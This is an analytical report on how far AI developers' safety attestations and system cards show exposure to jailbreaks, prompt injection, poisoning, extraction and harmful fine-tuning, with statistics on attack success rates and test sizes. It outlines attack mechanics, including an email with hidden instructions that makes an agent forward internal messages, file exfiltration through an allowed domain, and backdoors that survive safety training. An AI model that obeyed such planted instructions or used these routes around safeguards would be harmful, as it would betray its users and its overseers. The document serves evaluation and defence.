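# What AI developers' safety statements can and cannot show about exposure to specific attacks

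## What developers state about safety, and what counts as an attack class

Developers of large AI models commonly publish an account of the safety testing behind a release. Much of that testing is red teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) gives a working definition of AI red teaming as structured testing to find flaws and vulnerabilities, typically in a controlled setting and with the developer's collaboration. A safety attestation is a developer's own statement that it tested or protected a model in some way. People deciding whether to buy, insure or regulate a model often use such statements to judge how exposed it is to one particular kind of attack, which is a narrower question than the developer set out to answer.

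### Launch posts, system cards and risk reports

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, publishes three sorts of document that contain attestations. The shortest is the launch post, which announces a model and mostly describes its abilities and price. For instance, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) states that the two products are one underlying model, and that Fable has stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology so that anyone may use it. A buyer may see only the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives even less detail. It has a few lines on those safeguards and a general assurance that the company extensively tests its models against its own standards. It names no kind of attack and refers readers to the system card for details.

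A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its safety tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations in it and brought in outside firms for others. Cards can change after publication, so anyone who relies on one should note the version's date. Two days after releasing its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5, Anthropic issued a list of corrections, including some to the model names on figures.

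Risk reports appear less often than system cards and cover all of a developer's models together. They explain how the models' capabilities, the ways the developer fears they could cause harm, and the protective measures relate to one another. Each new system card then states how the new model changes that assessment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is organised around numbered claims, such as that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. One limitation the company acknowledges is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

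In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write that users, policymakers, investors and insurers need to verify that promised safeguards exist. They argue for independent audits partly because public information rarely gives the precise conditions of an evaluation, or shows whether its conclusions generalise or whether the developer softened or withheld bad findings.

### Five kinds of statement

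Attestations mix several kinds of statement, often within one paragraph. The Fable 5.1 card contains all five of the kinds that matter here.

Some statements describe a process. For example, Anthropic contracted a firm called Trajectory Labs to attack Fable 5.1's safeguards, and the firm spent roughly 74 hours and sent over 6,500 requests. These figures measure effort, but by themselves they don't show what the testers tried or what resulted.

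Other safety statements report a measured result. For example, on a benchmark of prompt injection attacks from the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker had a 0.1% chance of success against Fable 5.1 with one attempt and a 1.0% chance within 15 attempts. Statements of this kind are the easiest to check and dispute, provided the developer also discloses how it measured the result.

Some safety statements are reports that a search found nothing. Trajectory Labs found no universal jailbreak, meaning one input technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests, and Anthropic found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak. Anthropic grades jailbreaks by how much capability they add, how many tasks they work on, how little effort it takes to turn them into an attack, and how easy they are to discover. Its finding therefore does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. The company also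 says it does not expect its classifiers, the programs that screen requests and answers, to be perfectly robust.

A comparison with an earlier model can show improvement even when most attack attempts still succeed. In one set of coding tests, a strong automated attacker succeeded in 56.87% of its attempts against Fable 5.1, down from 86.87% against Fable 5.

Finally, some statements are commitments, such as Anthropic's promise to evaluate its models regularly against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publish the results. Because a commitment concerns future conduct, it is not evidence of how the current model behaves under attack, although outsiders can later check whether the company kept it.

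### Attack classes

To interpret any safety statement from a developer, the reader has to know which attacks it refers to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a vocabulary for this purpose. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current edition, sorts attacks by the type of AI system, the attacker's goal, the attacker's access, the attacker's knowledge of the system, and the stage of the system's life when the attack occurs.

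For generative models, they distinguish four goals. An attacker may want to stop others from using the system (availability), make it perform wrongly in a way that suits the attacker (integrity), obtain information it should protect (privacy), or get round the restrictions on what it will produce (misuse). They also distinguish four forms of access. The attacker may be able to send queries, or may control some of the training data, outside material that the model will read, such as web pages, or the model itself. An attack class is a group of attacks that share a goal, a point of entry and the access the attacker needs. The point of entry largely determines whether an attack happens during training or once the model is in use. The main classes compare as follows.

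| Attack class | Attacker's usual goal | Access needed | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Obtain output that the safeguards should block | Queries, as the user | In use |
| Prompt injection | Turn the system against its user | Control of material the model reads | In use |
| Data poisoning and backdoors | Plant behaviour that serves the attacker later | Control of some training data, or of a model passed on to others | In training |
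| Extraction | Obtain training data, hidden instructions or the model's parameters | Usually queries | Mostly in use |
| Harmful fine-tuning | Remove refusals and other built-in safeguards | Control of the model | After the developer's own training |

In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user. Vassilev and colleagues describe two broad families of manual methods. One exploits a conflict between a model's training to follow instructions and its training to refuse. The other puts a request into a form that the model can interpret but that its safety training did not cover. Attackers can also automate jailbreaking by using one model to write attacks on another and a third to judge the results.

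The victim of prompt injection is usually the user. The attack is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel, so text in a document can act as a command. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing hidden instructions for an AI agent to forward a month of internal messages. The user asks only for a summary of the inbox, but if the attack works, the agent forwards the messages as though the user had requested it. The attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a target. Vassilev and colleagues call this *indirect* prompt injection and use *direct* prompt injection for cases where a user overrides the instructions of an application's designer. Anthropic's card uses "prompt injection" alone to mean the indirect form.

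In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the text used to train a model. Developers gather this text from many websites, and an attacker who controls even a relatively small part of it may be able to change how the finished model behaves. The change can be a backdoor, a hidden response to a particular word or phrase, which may work as a universal jailbreak for anyone who knows the trigger. An attacker can also build a backdoor into a model and offer it to others. Researchers have found that such backdoors can survive both the recipient's own fine-tuning and additional safety training.

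Extraction covers several kinds of loss. A model may repeat personal details from its training data or reveal the hidden instructions that an application's designer wrote for it. Attackers can also learn about the model itself. Researchers have used queries alone to recover the internal dimensions and one layer of commercial language models. This is far less than the full weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model. Tests of the model's answers do not show whether someone could steal the full weights from a developer's servers, which is a matter of information security.

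Harmful fine-tuning, which Vassilev and colleagues call fine-tuning circumvention, means training a finished model further so that it no longer refuses harmful requests. The attacker needs either openly released weights or a service that lets customers fine-tune the developer's model.

One technique can fall into several attack classes. NIST's index lists indirect prompt injection under availability, integrity and privacy because attackers can use it for different ends. A test of whether planted text can make an agent leak data does not show whether planted text can make it summarise a contract wrongly.

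### What an attack success rate measures

Developers who measure resistance to an attack class often use the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts judged successful under a stated attack, budget, set of targets and judge. If an attacker makes *k* attempts in each of *N* scenarios and *s* attempts succeed in total, the attempt-level rate is *s*/(*Nk*). The scenario-level rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds. Anthropic reports both rates for prompt injection against Fable 5.1, with and without added safeguards.

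| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, automated attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%; 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 12.80%; 36 of 40 |
| Computer use, automated attacker | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 |
| Browser use, attacks first made against an older model | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 0%; 0 of 110 |

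All of these figures concern one product and one attack class, yet they range from zero to well over half. In the first row, 9.26% of attempts succeeded, but 77.5% of scenarios had at least one success within 200 attempts. If every attempt had the same independent 9.26% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts, 1 − (1 − 0.0926)²⁰⁰, would be almost 1, and the attack should have succeeded in all 40 scenarios, but it failed in nine. Some scenarios were therefore easier to attack than others, and the average understates the risk to a buyer whose own use resembles an easy one.

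Such numbers mean little unless the attack is specified. Gray Swan trained its coding attackers on the same scenarios it used for the test. Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive threat model, since real attackers seldom know the deployment in advance and risk detection with each try. That is a fair reason to think the coding rates are higher than real attackers would achieve. The browser test, by contrast, is biased toward low rates, because it reused attacks that testers had developed against Claude Opus 4.7 and had not tailored to Fable 5.1.

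An attack result may also describe a different model from the one named. When Fable 5.1's classifiers flag a request as risky, an older model, usually Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the first coding test, Opus 4.8 answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. No attack succeeded among the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, so the 9.26% success rate mostly describes Opus 4.8. It still describes what a customer would have encountered in that setting.

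The Trajectory Labs exercise had 11, four or zero successes, depending on the judge's criterion. The testers reported 11 candidate breaks. Four of those sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with help from a second, less capable model, and none produced a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

### From a statement to a conclusion about exposure

An attestation supports a conclusion about a particular attack only if four things hold together:

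1. The testers used attacks of the class in question.
2. They attacked the system that the reader will use, with the same model, safeguards and surface (the setting in which people reach the model, such as a chat app or a browser agent).
3. They tried hard enough, with a budget and skill comparable to those of the attackers the reader has in mind.
4. The result still holds for the system as it now runs.

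Strong evidence at one step cannot make up for missing evidence at another. For example, a thousand hours of jailbreak testing provide no evidence about poisoned training data.

Majumdar and colleagues criticize AI red teaming for concentrating on the model and neglecting the larger system of software, users and surroundings in which it operates. Changing the safeguards can alter the outcome even when the model's weights stay the same. In its June 2026 launch post for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5 would be about as well aligned as Mythos 5 because the two share an underlying model. For the 5.1 versions, Anthropic found that Fable scored slightly worse than Mythos on its own, because the older models that answer in Fable's place comply with some requests that Mythos would have refused.

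Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may underestimate the vulnerabilities that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit. They add that an evaluation measures a model at one moment, and that new attacks or further training can change the results. Brundage and colleagues say an audit's conclusions may, in some respects, stay valid for only days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them.

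Suppose a developer truthfully writes, "In 500 hours of expert testing, nobody found a universal jailbreak in our assistant." An insurance company wants the assistant to read claimants' emails and update their files, but worries that a claimant could hide instructions in an email to obtain someone else's records. The developer's sentence combines a process statement with a statement of absence, and both concern users who try to extract forbidden content. The insurer is worried about an outsider who needs only one email to work once, and the testers may never have connected the assistant to a mailbox. More hours of the same testing would not answer the insurer's question. To answer it, the developer would have to report how often the assistant acted on instructions planted in an email. The test would have to give the attacker a stated number of attempts, let him revise them, and use the same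 permissions and safeguards as the insurer's system.

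## Which attacks and which systems the published tests cover

To find out whether such a test already exists, the insurer could check a system card and note, for each attack test, the surface, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the attacker had, and which model answered. The table below does this for Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1. The last column gives the form of the result, because a reader can check a rate more easily than a description.

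### A coverage grid for Claude Fable 5.1

| Attack class | Surface | Safeguards | Attacker's budget | Model answering | Form of result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | Sealed cyber tasks, automated attacker | On | 400 calls per run | Fable 5.1 | Chart and prose |
| Jailbreak | Cyber tasks, outside testers | On | Over 6,500 requests (one firm); over 6,700 (another) | Fable 5.1 | Counts and prose |
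| Jailbreak | Questions in chat | On | Not stated | Fable 5.1 | Number |
| Jailbreak | Long conversations, developer interface and app | Off, except the app's system prompt | One scripted conversation at a time | Fable 5.1 | Rates by topic |
| Prompt injection | Coding | Injection probes on and off | 200 attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 | Rates |
| Prompt injection | Computer use | Injection probes on and off | 200 attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8 | Rates |
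| Prompt injection | Browser | All on, or injection probes off | 10 attempts per scenario | Fable 5.1, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 | Rates |
| Prompt injection | Tool use | Injection probes off | 1, 10 and 15 attempts | Fable 5.1, an older model at times | Rates |
| Data poisoning | None | None | None | None | Prose on data filtering |
| Extraction | None | None | None | None | Empty |
| Harmful fine-tuning | None | None | None | None | Empty |

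Injection probes are programs that inspect what an agent has just read and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. The classifiers that screen for cyber and biology misuse stayed on even where the probes were off.

The row closest to the insurer's case is tool use, in which an agent uses outside services such as a mailbox. Fable 5.1 had a 0.0% chance of a successful injection within 15 attempts in that row, but the attacks came ready-made from public competitions. The tests in which an attacker could refine its injections covered only coding and computer use. No test in the card involves someone who keeps rewording an email until a mail-reading agent follows the instructions in it.

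All the jailbreak tests with safeguards on are in the card's cybersecurity chapter. In the automated test, a language model without refusal training tries to get Fable 5.1 to complete a task such as simulated data theft. The attacking model finds out when a request is blocked, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A program then checks whether the goal was reached. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as "comparably robust" to Fable 5. Anthropic had removed two tasks, added seven and upgraded one of the graders since the previous report, so it reran the older models. Fable 5's score in the earlier card comes from a different version of the test and isn't directly comparable with the new results.

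Outside firms supplied the other results. 10a Labs sent its 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could be turned into a weapon. Gray Swan's automated attacker asked 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use questions, which have both legitimate and harmful applications. It got useful information on two of the dual-use questions. In another 24 scenarios, each involving code with a known flaw, the attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify the flaws and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic's policy permits both, and Gray Swan obtained no working exploit.

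The count of successful jailbreaks depends on the developer's policy as well as on the model. Anthropic lets Fable 5.1, like Opus 5, search source code for vulnerabilities, but it still blocks the same search in compiled programs because attackers use it more. A company that considers any help with finding vulnerabilities a failure would count more failures than Anthropic does.

The card's contents include no matching test for biology. The biology chapter measures what the model can do. A later chapter includes conversations about biological weapons, but these took place without the production classifiers. They therefore test the model's own refusals and provide little evidence about the classifiers, which a real attacker would also have to get past.

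The card has no attack test for the three classes at the bottom of the grid. Anthropic describes filtering and deduplicating its training data, but these are general measures, and the card does not report whether they would catch deliberately poisoned text. Anthropic's tests of "helpful-only" models, which have had less training to refuse, partly substitute for a test of harmful fine-tuning. The helpful-only version of Fable 5.1 scored 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 at running simulated influence campaigns. These scores indicate what an attacker would gain by removing the refusals, but not how hard removing them would be. An empty cell is not by itself a sign of weakness. If a developer keeps the weights private and sells no fine-tuning service, outsiders have no ordinary way to attempt harmful fine-tuning.

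Anthropic released the successor, Fable 5.2, on 9 November 2026. Two days later, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed its system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), whose outline includes a section on prompt injection. A customer of Fable 5.2 needs the figures from that section, because the September rates describe a different model and may describe different safeguards.

### What other developers publish

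Other developers' statements are harder to fit into a grid like this. The next table draws on OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* and xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026). The entries for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 come from a comparison by the technology news outlet VentureBeat.

| Model | Attack class | Published result | Form |
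|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreak, cyber | Refused 91.5% of requests; GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% | Number |
| GPT-6 Astra | Jailbreak, general | "Significantly more robust" than GPT-5.6 Sol | Prose |
| GPT-5.2 | Prompt injection | Benchmark scores, not split by surface or number of attempts | Number |
| Gemini 3 | Prompt injection | "Increased resistance" | Prose |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Harmful content | Percentage change from an earlier model | Relative number |
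| Grok 4.20 | Jailbreak | Violations on 0% to 2% of requests | Number |
| Grok 4.20 | Prompt injection | 33% of attacks succeeded | Number |

OpenAI's 91.5% is a refusal rate on its own set of cyber jailbreaks. It covers only what the company calls the model layer. Customers also face classifiers and later account checks, so the full system may block more than the figure suggests. OpenAI's broader claim, repeated in the system card, is that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol. That claim is based on "offline tests" and on internal and external jailbreak testing, and it doesn't include how often attacks still succeed.

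Relative scores have the same drawback, since a ten-point fall in violations could take a model from 12% to 2% or from 90% to 80%. Google DeepMind says its results come from automated evaluations, not human evaluation or red teaming. Gemini 3.1 Pro is older than Gemini 4, so even an absolute rate for it would not establish how Gemini 4 behaves.

The Grok 4.20 card shows why the grid should include the attack class. A third of the injection attacks succeeded, but someone who read only the jailbreak results would think the model almost impossible to subvert.

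In September, Google's competitor Anthropic published Gray Swan benchmark results that included Gemini 3.7 Flash. Among the models not made by Anthropic, it was the most resistant, with a 9.2% chance of a successful injection within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is only approximate. Anthropic understands that Gray Swan tested other developers' models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The comparison also leaves out models that the competition's human attackers had targeted, because the attacks are often tailored to those models and make them look worse.

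VentureBeat compared what three developers disclose and reported that, in February 2026, only Anthropic published injection rates for each surface, rates over repeated attempts, and results with safeguards on and off. The comparison is useful to buyers but is not a systematic review, because it covers one model from each company and its categories closely follow the contents of Anthropic's card. One category, the number of previously unknown software flaws the model discovered, has no bearing on whether the model resists attack. VentureBeat also notes that Anthropic had stopped reporting direct prompt injection because it considered the indirect kind more relevant to businesses. That reasoning may be right, but the card now lacks a result that earlier cards included.

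### How much the surface changes the result

The Claude Opus 4.6 system card of February 2026 is a standard example of how much results can differ between surfaces. According to VentureBeat, injection attacks in a coding environment failed every time, even without safeguards. On a graphical interface, where the model works through windows and buttons, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

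Those last two percentages match 11 out of 14 and 8 out of 14. The computer-use test in Anthropic's September card has 14 scenarios and allows 200 attempts at each, so the February figures are very probably the shares of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded at least once. The 78.6% figure is not the chance that the 200th attempt would work, or the share of businesses an attacker would breach. The safeguards appear to have reduced the number of breached scenarios from 11 to 8.

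VentureBeat describes the comparison with coding as the same attack moved from one setting to the other, but the attacks may have differed. In the September tests, Gray Swan optimised its attackers on the scenarios for each surface, so both the scenarios and the attacks changed with the surface. If the February tests worked the same way, some of the gap could come from how hard the scenarios were or how well the attacker had trained.

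By September the order had reversed. Without injection probes, the attacker succeeded in 31 of 40 coding scenarios against Fable 5.1 (77.5%) but only 2 of 14 computer-use scenarios (14.3%). A buyer who assumed from the Opus 4.6 card that coding agents are safe and graphical ones are not would have been wrong about Fable 5.1. Buyers can infer little about one surface from the result for another, and the ranking of surfaces can change with the model, the attacker and the safeguards.

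Attacks can also exploit the software around the model. Shortly after Anthropic launched Claude Cowork, an agent that works with a user's files, the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a document and got the agent to send out confidential files. According to VentureBeat, the files left through an Anthropic web address that the product's restrictions allowed. A test that records only whether the model obeys hidden instructions would miss the second half of the attack, which depended on where the product was allowed to send data.

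### What 28 scenarios can represent

When Claude Opus 5 launched in July 2026, an injection had a reported 2.0% chance of succeeding against it within 15 attempts on the Gray Swan benchmark, which had 28 scenarios. In September, after adding nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the benchmark, Anthropic reported a rate of 4.8% for the same model and number of attempts. The new results also included answers from the older models that step in when a classifier flags a request. Either change could have raised the rate, so a buyer who had treated 2.0% as a fixed property of Opus 5 would have been misled.

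An average over so few scenarios can hide very different risks. If all 28 count equally, a 2.0% average could mean that the attack succeeds 2% of the time in every scenario, or 56% of the time in one and never in the other 27. Readers need the rate for each scenario, or at least for each surface, to tell these cases apart. Anthropic gives rates by surface for Fable 5.1. Within 15 attempts, they were 4.1% for computer use, 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for tool use, so the overall 1.0% is a poor estimate for any of the three.

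The scenarios come from public competitions and involve irreversible harms: stolen or destroyed data, compromised systems and unintended payments. They are not a random sample of what businesses do with AI agents. They cover the leaked records that worry the insurer, but not subtler harms such as a distorted summary. Gray Swan also selected attacks that worked against several models, which favours general techniques over ones that exploit the quirks of a single product.

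Even with a small set of scenarios, the benchmark can indicate whether Fable 5.1 resists these attacks better than Opus 5 does, because every model is tested on the same ones. It is much weaker evidence of how often an attack would succeed in a company's own system.

### How the tested system can differ from the one in use

Two customers can buy the same model and receive different protection. One reason is the system prompt, the standing instructions an application places before every conversation. In a test of plainly harmful requests, Anthropic found that Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly 94.67% of the time through the developer interface with no system prompt, and 99.53% of the time in the Claude app. Harmful answers were about eleven times as common without the app's instructions. The difference in percentage points was larger in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, where appropriate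 responses rose from 60% to 94%.

A business that builds on the developer interface writes its own system prompt and does not inherit the app's. In the June card for Fable 5, Anthropic reported safety problems that it had largely dealt with by updating the app's prompt, leaving work on the model itself for future releases. The update did not help customers who use the model outside the app.

The system prompt doesn't always help, though. In Anthropic's tests of long conversations about election integrity, Fable 5.1 scored 90% through the developer interface and 88% in the app, a difference well within the margin of error.

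Classifiers that reroute requests to an older model create a larger difference. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and all the successful attacks were among these rather than the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. In the browser test without injection probes, rerouted sessions made up about 16% of attempts but 21 of the 29 successes.

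The classifiers decided which model answered, so Fable 5.1 received the requests that had not been flagged, and these may have been the less dangerous ones. The evidence therefore doesn't quite support the conclusion that Fable 5.1 itself resists these attacks and only the substitute is weak. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily check how Fable 5.1 would have handled the flagged requests, since Anthropic now requires external testers to leave its blocking classifiers on.

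What happens to a flagged request also depends on how the customer connects. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 with major gains* (The Decoder) reports that Fable 5 told users of the web version and apps when Opus 4.8 had taken over, whereas the developer interface blocked the request by default. An attack that succeeds through Opus 4.8 in the apps may therefore produce an error in the developer interface. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) draws attention to a passage in the Fable 5 card about safeguards that gave no sign when they limited the model's usefulness for developing rival AI systems. A tester who hits a hidden limit may record a refusal or incompetence without knowing that a safeguard caused it.

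Tests can also run with the wrong settings. Gray Swan discovered that some runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had let the model reason before answering, because Anthropic had changed the default. With the setting corrected, the attacker's success rate against Opus 5 in computer use was 0.18% with thinking and 3.57% without. Customers who switched thinking off to save time or money could have relied on figures that made their configuration look much safer than it was. By contrast, the browser test without injection probes covers a configuration that customers cannot buy, because Cowork always runs the probes.

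Differences between model versions are less visible. Developers save many snapshots of a model during training, and an outside tester may receive an early one. xAI gave its external evaluators an early version of the Grok 4.20 checkpoint. Anthropic ran most of its Fable 5.1 tests on the final snapshot, but the app results used a "near-final" system prompt. These gaps are probably small in most cases, but readers have to trust the developer on that. Confirming that two models are the same is a job for an independent audit.

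Safeguards also change after the card comes out. Fable 5's card dates from June 2026. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that by 1 July Anthropic had added a classifier that blocked one particular jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reported that in August the company cut biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring dual-use work such as virology. So within two months the June card was probably too pessimistic about one attack and out of date on biology. The September card's summary states that Fable 5.1 has "the same biological safeguards we deployed with Claude Fable 5", which could mean the June version or the August one.

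OpenAI also varies protection by customer, applying stricter measures to Astra for accounts it considers higher risk. A red team using a flagged account and an attacker using an unflagged one could therefore face different defences on the same day.

### Why developers withhold detail

Anthropic has published some of its reasons for leaving things out. It asked Claude Mythos 5 to compare a draft of the Fable 5.1 card's alignment chapter with the company's internal discussions, and it printed the instructions. In them, Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to respect limits on publishing competitively sensitive information, details that would draw attention to ways of misusing the model, and claims the company has not substantiated. Mythos 5 called the draft accurate but noted some omissions, including two incidents seen by outside partners. Anthropic replied that it needed the partners' approval to describe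 them and considered both less worrying than an incident it had reported. The exchange concerns the model's own conduct, not its resistance to attackers, but the reasons would also apply to attack tests.

The risk of misuse is a convincing reason to withhold working attack prompts. It is a much weaker reason to withhold the number of attempts, the surface attacked, the safeguards in force or the share of attacks that succeeded. Anthropic publishes all of these for prompt injection, and they tell an attacker little except that some surfaces are easier to attack than others. Developers that say only that a model is "more robust than before" can hardly cite security as the reason for omitting the success rate.

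Competitive sensitivity may justify secrecy about how a classifier works, but outsiders can't tell whether a developer left something out to protect a trade secret or to hide an embarrassing result. Holding back unsubstantiated claims is good practice in principle, though a company could easily demand more proof of bad news than of good. Publishing the number of tests run, including those judged inconclusive, would make this bias easier to detect. The need for third-party approval is the easiest of these obstacles to remove, because a developer can settle what it may publish before testing starts.

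## How much a clean test result proves

Suppose a developer reports that testers sent its model 520 harmful requests and got no harmful answers. That is a realistic test size, since AdvBench, a widely used public set of harmful requests, has 520. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual range at 100 to 500 and found researchers testing on as few as 40. Many models that occasionally give a harmful answer would pass such a test, as would a model that never gives one.

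### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance that the model answers a request of the tested kind harmfully, and *n* the number of requests. If the requests are independent, the chance of a clean result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the value at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 520 requests, the rule gives 0.58% and the exact equation gives 0.57%, or about one in 174.

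The 95% means that if the true rate were 0.57% or higher, a test of this size would come out clean at most one time in twenty. It does not mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being below 0.57%, because that chance also depends on what was known about the model before the test.

Even a failure rate at the bound can matter in use, because a model that complies with 0.57% of hostile requests has a 68% chance of complying with at least one of 200 independent requests. The bound also applies only to requests drawn in the same way as those in the test, so it does not cover attackers who choose their inputs.

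### Common harms and rare harms

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the same formula but asks how much a clean result should change someone's mind. One way to answer is to calculate how often a bad model would pass. A model with a true harm rate of 1 in 1,000 has a 59.4% chance of getting through 520 prompts without a harmful answer, since 0.999⁵²⁰ = 0.594. The test would need 2,995 prompts to bring that chance below 5%.

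Kaur's other measure is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two hypotheses predict the same result. One hypothesis is that the model has an elevated harm rate, *p*ᵤ. The other is that it has an acceptable rate, *p*ₛ, which Kaur sets at half of *p*ᵤ because a 50% reduction is the improvement that safety reports most often claim. For a clean result the ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − *p*ᵤ) / (1 − *p*ₛ)]ⁿ

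Multiplying the odds that the model has the elevated rate before the test by the ratio Λ₀ gives the odds after it, so a ratio of 1 changes nothing. With 520 prompts and rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the ratio is 0.77, and someone who was 50% confident that the model had the elevated rate would end at about 44%. With rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the ratio is 0.07, and the same person would end at about 7%.

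The difference comes from how many harmful answers one should expect. At a rate of 1 in 100, 520 prompts should produce about five harmful answers, so getting none would be surprising. At 1 in 1,000 they should produce about 0.5 on average, and at 1 in 100,000 almost none, so a safe model and an unsafe one would both give a clean result. The table shows how quickly the required sample grows as the rate falls. The largest of the eight public test sets that Kaur reviewed had 2,100 items.

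| True harm rate | Chance of passing 520 prompts | Chance of passing 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring the chance below 5% | Prompts needed to cut the odds tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | 299 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 | 460,514 |

The evidence needed depends on the stakes. Suppose a regulator thinks releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds that the model is safe. The likelihood ratio has to fall to 0.01 before release becomes the better choice. Kaur calculates that this would take 915 clean prompts if the elevated rate is 1 in 100, and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

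Kaur assumes that no one could run more than 100,000 independent trials. Even with that many, a clean result cannot halve the odds if the elevated rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, and Kaur argues that developers should then rely on other kinds of evidence. Anthropic makes a similar point about misbehaviour by its own models in the September card for Claude Fable 5.1, where it says that some behaviours are too rare for any feasible number of investigations to characterise well. It calls this an inherent limitation of behavioural evaluations.

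A developer can partly get round the problem by having graders also count borderline answers, which are more common than serious ones. This raises the measured rate and makes a test of the same size more informative. But the result is then about borderline answers, and the developer has to show that these are correlated with the serious ones.

Kaur also concludes that for harms more common than about 1.3 in 1,000, a clean run of 520 prompts is stronger evidence than a single harmful answer. The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't show that a clean benchmark can outweigh a demonstrated failure. At Kaur's illustrative rate of 1%, the two hypotheses predict about five harmful answers and about two and a half. A single harmful answer is fewer than either predicts, so it also favours the safer model.

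Comparing two models takes more data than bounding the rate of one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, a developer would need about 3,700 prompts for each model. With 520, the chance is about 23%. This matters for the many attestations that say only that a new model is safer than the last. In Anthropic's September computer-use test, two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five against Claude Opus 5, and the company says it cannot distinguish the difference from noise.

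### Prompts that resemble one another

These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but test sets contain many near-copies. Beyer and colleagues note that AdvBench consists mainly of simple prompts with a highly repetitive structure. A model that refuses one request will probably refuse nine rewordings of it, so the ten refusals carry less information than refusals of ten unrelated requests.

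The standard correction, from survey sampling, divides *n* by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones and ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a family. When ρ is 0 the prompts are independent, and when it is 1 each family counts as a single prompt. In one of Kaur's examples, families of 25 with a correlation of only 0.1 have a design effect of 3.4. The 520 prompts then count as about 153 independent ones, and the rule of three gives a bound of roughly 2% instead of 0.57%. This is an approximation, because the exact bound requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur recommends a model that represents the dependence directly.

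In Anthropic's browser test of Fable 5.1 with all safeguards on, no attack succeeded in 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. How much this proves depends on whether we count attempts or scenarios. Counting the 1,100 attempts would put the upper bound on the success rate per attempt at 0.27%, while counting the 110 scenarios puts the upper bound on the share that an attacker would breach within ten attempts at 2.7%.

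The scenario count is a safer basis than the attempt count, because attempts at the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. With the injection probes off, all 29 successful attempts came from ten scenarios. Even if those successes were spread as evenly as possible across the ten, the correlation between attempts at the same scenario (ρ) would be about 0.19, and the 1,100 attempts would provide no more information than about 400 independent ones.

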